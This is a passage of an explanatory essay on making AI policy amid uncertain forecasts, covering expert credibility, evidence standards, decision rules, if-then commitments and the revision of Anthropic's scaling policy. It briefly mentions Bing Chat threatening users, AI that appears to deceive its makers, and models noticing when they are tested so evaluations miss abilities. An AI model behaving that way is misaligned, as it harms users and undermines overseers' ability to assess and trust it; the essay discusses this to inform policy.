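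Individual scientists can also lose credibility when they appear political. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, asked 1,700 Americans to rate fictional academics whose Twitter posts showed different political leanings. Respondents rated strong Democrats 11% less credible than neutral academics, and strong Republicans 39% less credible. In another test, just posting about research on a politically sensitive subject lowered an economist's credibility with some readers.

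None of these experiments involved AI, but they suggest that an AI researcher risks little credibility by recommending a policy that people don't yet associate with a party, and a good deal by endorsing a candidate. Recommending the same policy could become riskier if AI regulation became a partisan issue. Credibility is also only one consideration, and a researcher who has strong evidence of a serious danger may reasonably accept losing some credibility.

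### When the forecaster stands to gain

Listeners may also distrust an expert who would profit from being believed, and nearly everyone prominent in the AI debate would. AI company leaders attract investors by forecasting rapid progress, and may also attract them by warning that their product could be dangerously powerful. Strict rules can burden smaller rivals more than the leaders' own companies. Many employees of AI companies own shares in them. Campaign groups raise money from people who are alarmed, while investors and companies that would face regulation gain from public calm. Leopold Aschenbrenner started an AI investment fund after publishing a forecast of very fast progress.

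Employees who resign in protest usually give something up, so they are more likely to be sincere. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and was prepared to lose his shares rather than promise not to criticise the company. But resigning can also bring an audience and a job with a campaign group, and sincere people can be wrong, as Ehrlich was in his famine forecasts.

When people stand to gain from a claim, their endorsement is weaker evidence for it, but the claim is no less likely to be true. Suppose an official thinks a forecast has a 50% chance of being right. An expert with nothing to gain would endorse it nine times in ten if it were right and one time in ten if it were wrong, so this expert's endorsement should raise the official's estimate to 90%. A chief executive who needs investors might endorse it nine times in ten either way. The official should then keep the estimate at 50%, not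 lower it.

Makers of vitamin C tablets paid for Pauling's campaign, which was a good reason to want independent trials. The trials showed that he was wrong, but the funding was no evidence of that, because the companies would have been just as eager to pay if he had been right. Similarly, Todd found that AI company leaders' promises tend to come true somewhat late. An official who corrected for that bias could still learn something from a promise.

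Issues in Science and Technology reports that at a conference in 2003, Bruce Smith asked the Republican and Democratic staff directors of a congressional science committee whom they turned to most often for scientific advice. Both named their favourite lobbyist. They said lobbyists have to give accurate information because those who mislead Congress lose their reputations. An AI company that forecasts next year's capabilities runs some of the same risk, because people will soon know whether it was right. Someone who forecasts extinction, or rules it out, doesn't face such an early test, so officials have more reason to ask that person for evidence they can check now.

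## How can policy be made before the forecasts are settled?

Officials who ask for evidence about the dangers of AI may wait years for it, while companies release stronger models every few months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this the *evidence dilemma*. A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. In 1976 the American government acted early and vaccinated a fifth of the country against a flu pandemic that never came. It also restricted spray cans before chemists agreed about the damage to the ozone layer, when waiting would have risked serious harm.

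### How much evidence to ask for

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, and 16 co-authors argued that risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. They wanted researchers to measure *marginal risk*, meaning how much AI adds to dangers that exist without it, and to draw up a blueprint that matches policies to conditions. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Bommasani, Arora and colleagues wrote that policy must also help to produce scientific evidence. They suggested that when experts disagree about a kind of risk, policymakers can look for ways to speed up research on it.

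Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell had already replied to the 2024 article in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They accept that policy needs evidence, but think that setting the standard too high makes the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others, and there is no data on an unprecedented failure until it happens. Many researchers who could look for problems work for the companies that would face regulation, or have taken money from them.

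Casper and colleagues add that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". They print this beside a very similar 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing a Californian AI bill. They also complain that five of the 2024 article's authors had not disclosed their ties to AI companies. The article later gained a note that several unnamed authors had unlisted affiliations.

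The danger of tobacco was real, so the case shows how people can abuse a call for more evidence but not how often such a call is right. Someone who had demanded more evidence before cutting off food aid to India in 1968 would have been right. The argument about disclosure is stronger. If companies hold the evidence and nobody can make them share it, a real danger may never meet the standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues conclude that the first rules should produce evidence, and they list 15 goals for such rules.

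So the two groups disagree less than the titles suggest, since both want governments to help produce evidence. California has moved the same way. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill, saying that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts he then commissioned, takes a broader view of evidence. It says that sound policy analysis also draws on prediction, technical methods and historical experience, and that governments may have only an early window in which to act.

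Disclosure rules can't end the dilemma, because they can only reveal what existing models do, and people who fear a future superintelligence want governments to act before there is one to test. Officials then need a rule for deciding whether to act, and each of the usual rules fails in some cases.

### Where the decision rules break down

Maximising expected value works well for moderate risks, but tiny chances of vast losses can dominate the calculation. American agencies value a life at $10 million, which makes the lives of 8 billion people worth $80 quadrillion. A policy that costs $10 billion is then worth adopting if it lowers the chance of extinction by one in eight million. Nobody can estimate so small a change, because estimates of the chance of extinction are too unreliable. An opponent could claim that the policy *raises* the chance by one in eight million, perhaps by driving research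 to a less careful country, and the same rule would forbid it. Counting future generations makes the problem worse.

One remedy is to ignore any probability below some cutoff, but the cutoff is arbitrary, and people can get around it without meaning to. If a million separate decisions each raise the risk of catastrophe by one in a hundred million, together they raise it by about 1%, even though the risk from each one would be ignored.

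Policymakers can apply a precautionary rule without calculating expected harms and benefits. In its strict form, the rule forbids anything that might cause a catastrophe until somebody shows that it is safe. But new rules carry risks too. A ban on strong models might delay a vaccine, or leave hospitals without the software they need to repel an attack. Sarma and colleagues list other harms of acting too soon: rules that large companies can afford and startups can't, barriers to openly shared models that leave power with a few laboratories, and research that nobody does. They point out that these harms are easy to overlook because they are spread out and arrive late, and nobody can count the inventions that never happened. A strict precautionary rule would therefore forbid both the model and the ban. People who use the rule in practice have already decided which risks count, usually those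 of the new technology.

A *robust policy* is one that does acceptably well under every plausible forecast. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments hire technical experts, learn to test AI systems, track trends and set up forums for international coordination. These measures would be useful whether AI transforms the economy in 2030 or in 2050, and even if it does so through a quite different technology.

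The weakness of this rule is that somebody has to decide which forecasts are plausible and what is acceptable. Some heads of AI companies expect human-level AI within one to four years, and Sarma and colleagues concede that many of their preparations wouldn't mature in time. Hiring more government testers is a poor answer to a real risk of extinction. Someone who believes in that risk won't find hiring testers acceptable in the future that matters most, and a sceptic will say the same of a halt. The search for robust policies tends to lead to modest ones that restrict nobody. These are worth having, but they don't resolve the dispute over more restrictive ones.

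### What waiting is worth

The fourth approach is to delay irreversible decisions until more information arrives. Suppose a company wants to publish a model that anyone can download, after which nobody can recall it. In this invented example, there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case it will do $100 billion of harm. A permanent ban would forfeit $30 billion of benefits.

The government could also delay the model's release for a year while researchers test it, which would forfeit $3 billion of those benefits. The tests catch nine out of ten dangerous models and never flag a harmless one. If they find a danger, the government bans the model permanently, forfeiting the remaining $27 billion. Otherwise the company publishes the model.

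Doing nothing has an expected loss of $20 billion, and the permanent ban costs $30 billion. The temporary restriction, which is reversible, costs $3 billion, plus an 18% chance of losing another $27 billion and a 2% chance that a dangerous model slips through and does $100 billion of harm. Its expected loss is $9.9 billion, well below the other two. In each of the other rows, one number is different and the restriction is no longer the best choice.

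| Number changed | Do nothing | Ban permanently | Restrict for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 billion | $30 billion | **$9.9 billion** |
| The harm is $2,000 billion | $400 billion | **$30 billion** | $47.9 billion |
| The chance of danger is 2% | **$2 billion** | $30 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Officials lift the restriction in only 40% of the cases where tests find nothing | **$20 billion** | $30 billion | $21.9 billion |

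If the harm is large enough, one missed danger in ten is too many, and the permanent ban becomes the best choice. People who expect extinction reason roughly this way. If the danger is unlikely enough, even a year's delay does more harm than good.

Supporters of temporary measures most often leave out the last row. A restriction is reversible only if somebody will actually reverse it, and governments find that difficult, as officials learned from the 1976 vaccination programme. The calculation should therefore include the probability that a pause would become permanent, as Bostrom worries it would. Legislators can lower that probability by writing in an expiry date or a regular review, as the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol did with its adjustable limits.

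Waiting also doesn't help if the government learns nothing useful in the meantime. If the year's tests could not distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, the government would have paid $3 billion and would face the same choice as before.

### A different trigger for each policy

A government can also decide in advance which events it will act on, instead of waiting for forecasts to be settled. Sarma and colleagues argue that different events should trigger different policies.

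| Policy | What should prompt it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety measures | A model demonstrates a dangerous capability | The model is a concern once it exists, even if nobody is selling it yet |
| Help for workers | Measured changes in jobs, wages and productivity | These are observable, and usually leave time to respond |
| Research, training of specialists and computing infrastructure | Nothing; support continues whatever the forecasts | They take years to build, and stopping and starting is expensive |

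The first row means that a government needs access to models before their release and staff who can test them. Sarma and colleagues also want security officials to plan for dangerous capabilities to arrive at the earlier of the plausible dates, because building a testing programme too soon is a much smaller mistake than meeting such a capability unprepared. They accept that a capability shown in a test may not change much in the world, and Active Site's trial with laboratory novices is one example.

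The approach in the second row lets a government wait for job losses before it pays for help, but the government needs to set up the programs earlier. Extra money for unemployment insurance, places on training courses and benefits that workers keep when they change employer all take years to legislate and administer. The approach also assumes that disruption will be gradual. If AI took over a large share of office work quickly, new kinds of jobs might not appear in time, and retraining would not be enough.

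Economists still disagree about whether AI caused the gap in young people's employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. If help for workers depended on proving the cause, it might never come. Tying help to the employment figures would be simpler, since a clerk who has lost a job needs an income whether the cause was AI or interest rates.

Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make officials reconsider any plan based on slow progress: AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they advise against tying a fixed response to these signs. AI has already passed professional exams and surpassed tests meant to stay difficult for years, and policy hardly changed. Officials struggle to specify a threshold in advance, and experts disagree about what it means when a model reaches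 it.

Their alternative, a prompt to reconsider, lets officials use whatever they have learned since, but it also lets them do nothing after reconsidering. Others have tried to build the trip wire.

### Agreeing on the condition

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated condition is observed. The best-known primer is the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, who had helped the testing organisation METR develop the idea. In Karnofsky's main example, the condition is a model whose advice would give an amateur a substantial chance (say, above 10%) of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The company must then make sure that users can't extract such advice and that terrorists can't steal the model. Until it can, it must not release the model or even store it.

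People with opposite forecasts can sign the same promise to adopt strict safeguards if a model gains a given capability. Someone who expects the capability next year expects the safeguards next year, while someone who never expects it thinks the company has agreed to little more than some tests. The signatories don't have to agree on a date, but they do have to agree, before anyone has seen such a model, that the capability would be dangerous and that the safeguards would work and be worth the burden. Karnofsky says that whether any such commitment is wise depends on those specifics.

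Somebody must also choose the condition. Some critics doubt that companies would keep to one they had chosen themselves. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks readers to imagine what people would have written in 2020, such as a promise to halt if an AI appeared to deceive its makers. The post argues that AI has since done such things, or nearly so, and that companies should therefore pause. A condition from 2020 might have been a bad one, of course. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that an early trigger of its own, based on a model's ability to operate independently, did not warrant stricter safeguards after all, and turned it into a prompt for more testing. That may have been a sensible correction, but outsiders can't easily tell a correction from an excuse when the company that made the promise also rewrites it. (Thresholds of training compute are harder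 to reinterpret, but they are worse guides to danger.)

Measurement is harder still, because nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would give amateurs an AI model and see whether they could make the weapon. Karnofsky describes substitutes ranging from laboratory trials with harmless materials to simple quizzes. Most testers use the quizzes, which are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that fails them is probably safe, but strong models now pass many of them, which shows very little about whether they could help an amateur make the weapon. Bengio and colleagues write that models have become more likely to notice when they are being tested, so a test may also miss an ability the model has.

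In 2024 only the companies themselves enforced their promises. Karnofsky hoped that these voluntary promises would lead to industry standards and outside audits, and that governments could start writing proven practices into law in as little as two years or so. He didn't expect voluntary promises to keep companies from large commercial opportunities for long. He also recommended an "escape clause" that would free a company from its promise if a rival that had made none was about to build a stronger model. By the end of 2025, 12 companies had published or updated a safety framework, according to Bengio and colleagues.

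### What happened to Anthropic's promise

Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, in September 2023. The framework set out capability levels, stricter safeguards for each successive level, and a commitment to pause if the company reached a level before the safeguards were ready. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a version that contains no general commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

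The old framework had some success. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer show that its newest model was safe from misuse by people trying to make biological weapons, so it switched on the next set of safeguards, including filters that block dangerous requests. Karnofsky, who joined the company in January 2025 and led the rewriting of the framework, thinks Anthropic would not have built such strong protections without the promise. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish similar documents.

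Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change. First, its models pass most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time it finished. Second, governments did not act. Anthropic had hoped that officials would impose safeguards on everyone once a model reached a threshold, but ambiguous results don't persuade them to. Third, one company can't meet the highest requirements alone. RAND says its top standard for protecting a model from theft by the most capable states is "currently not possible".

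Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds a fourth, the most troubling for the idea. If staff had concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher lines, the company would have had to stop, at great cost and with little visible benefit to the public. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models had not crossed those lines. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments, but he did not want the people assessing the risk to work under that pressure.

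Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Alone, it will keep its existing safeguards, publish a "roadmap" of safety goals that it calls nonbinding, and report on its models' risks every three to six months. It still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and this promise lasts only as long as the lead. The second is when all its serious competitors can show that they have catastrophic risk under control, and it can't yet match them. In April, Anthropic clarified that it also remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

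Headlines about a dropped pledge are therefore right about the general commitment, but the old promise was conditional too. From 2024, it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was passing the same threshold without equivalent ones. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if others were lax, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do or if it has a clear lead.

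Williams and Freund think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. They also regret that a report admitting to high risk won't raise as much alarm as a real pause would have. The new reports rely mostly on the company's own account, and outside review is required only under narrow conditions, though since April a trust that helps oversee the company can also ask for a review. Williams and Freund still prefer an honest framework to a promise that Anthropic would probably have broken or found a way out of, and they value the new reports, which also cover some models that the company uses only internally.

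The complaint about trust is harder to answer. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that Anthropic was right to admit it wouldn't keep its promise, but argues that people had relied on that promise. Oliver Habryka, one of the critics Mowshowitz quotes, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the framework bound the company. Another employee had scolded a sceptic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic replied that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky answers that the framework always allowed for revision, and that a rigid promise about a fast-moving technology may turn out to require the wrong thing. He concedes that Anthropic gave too strong an impression that it had bound itself. Both points are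 sound, so a company's own if-then promise is good evidence of its intentions but poor evidence of what it will do under pressure.

Anthropic's reasoning about competitors assumes that a pause by one company would not make the world safer if the others carried on. Many people who want a pause agree, which is why they ask for laws and treaties. Habryka thinks Anthropic should stop building stronger models and campaign for a general pause, but not because an unworkable promise obliges it to. Williams and Freund argue that a company that believes only collective action can work should campaign harder for regulation. Karnofsky doubts that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some companies slightly behind the leaders would welcome a rival's pause as an opportunity.

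A legislature could fix some of what failed by setting the same condition for every company, having people who don't work for any of them do the testing, and penalizing violations. None of the three laws that Anthropic mentions does this for the costly safeguards. In Karnofsky's experience, lawmakers mostly require what companies already do, so safeguards that no company can afford to adopt alone are the least likely to become law.

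A law would still have to deal with ambiguous test results. Anthropic's strictest recommendations for the industry apply to a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. METR estimates Anthropic's speed-up at about twofold, but it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so the estimate doesn't settle whether the threshold has been met. Lawmakers would have to decide beforehand what should happen in such a case, and the answer could differ from one measure to another. "We can't rule it out" was enough to justify filters that Anthropic could run at reasonable cost but, in the company's own judgment, not enough to justify stopping.
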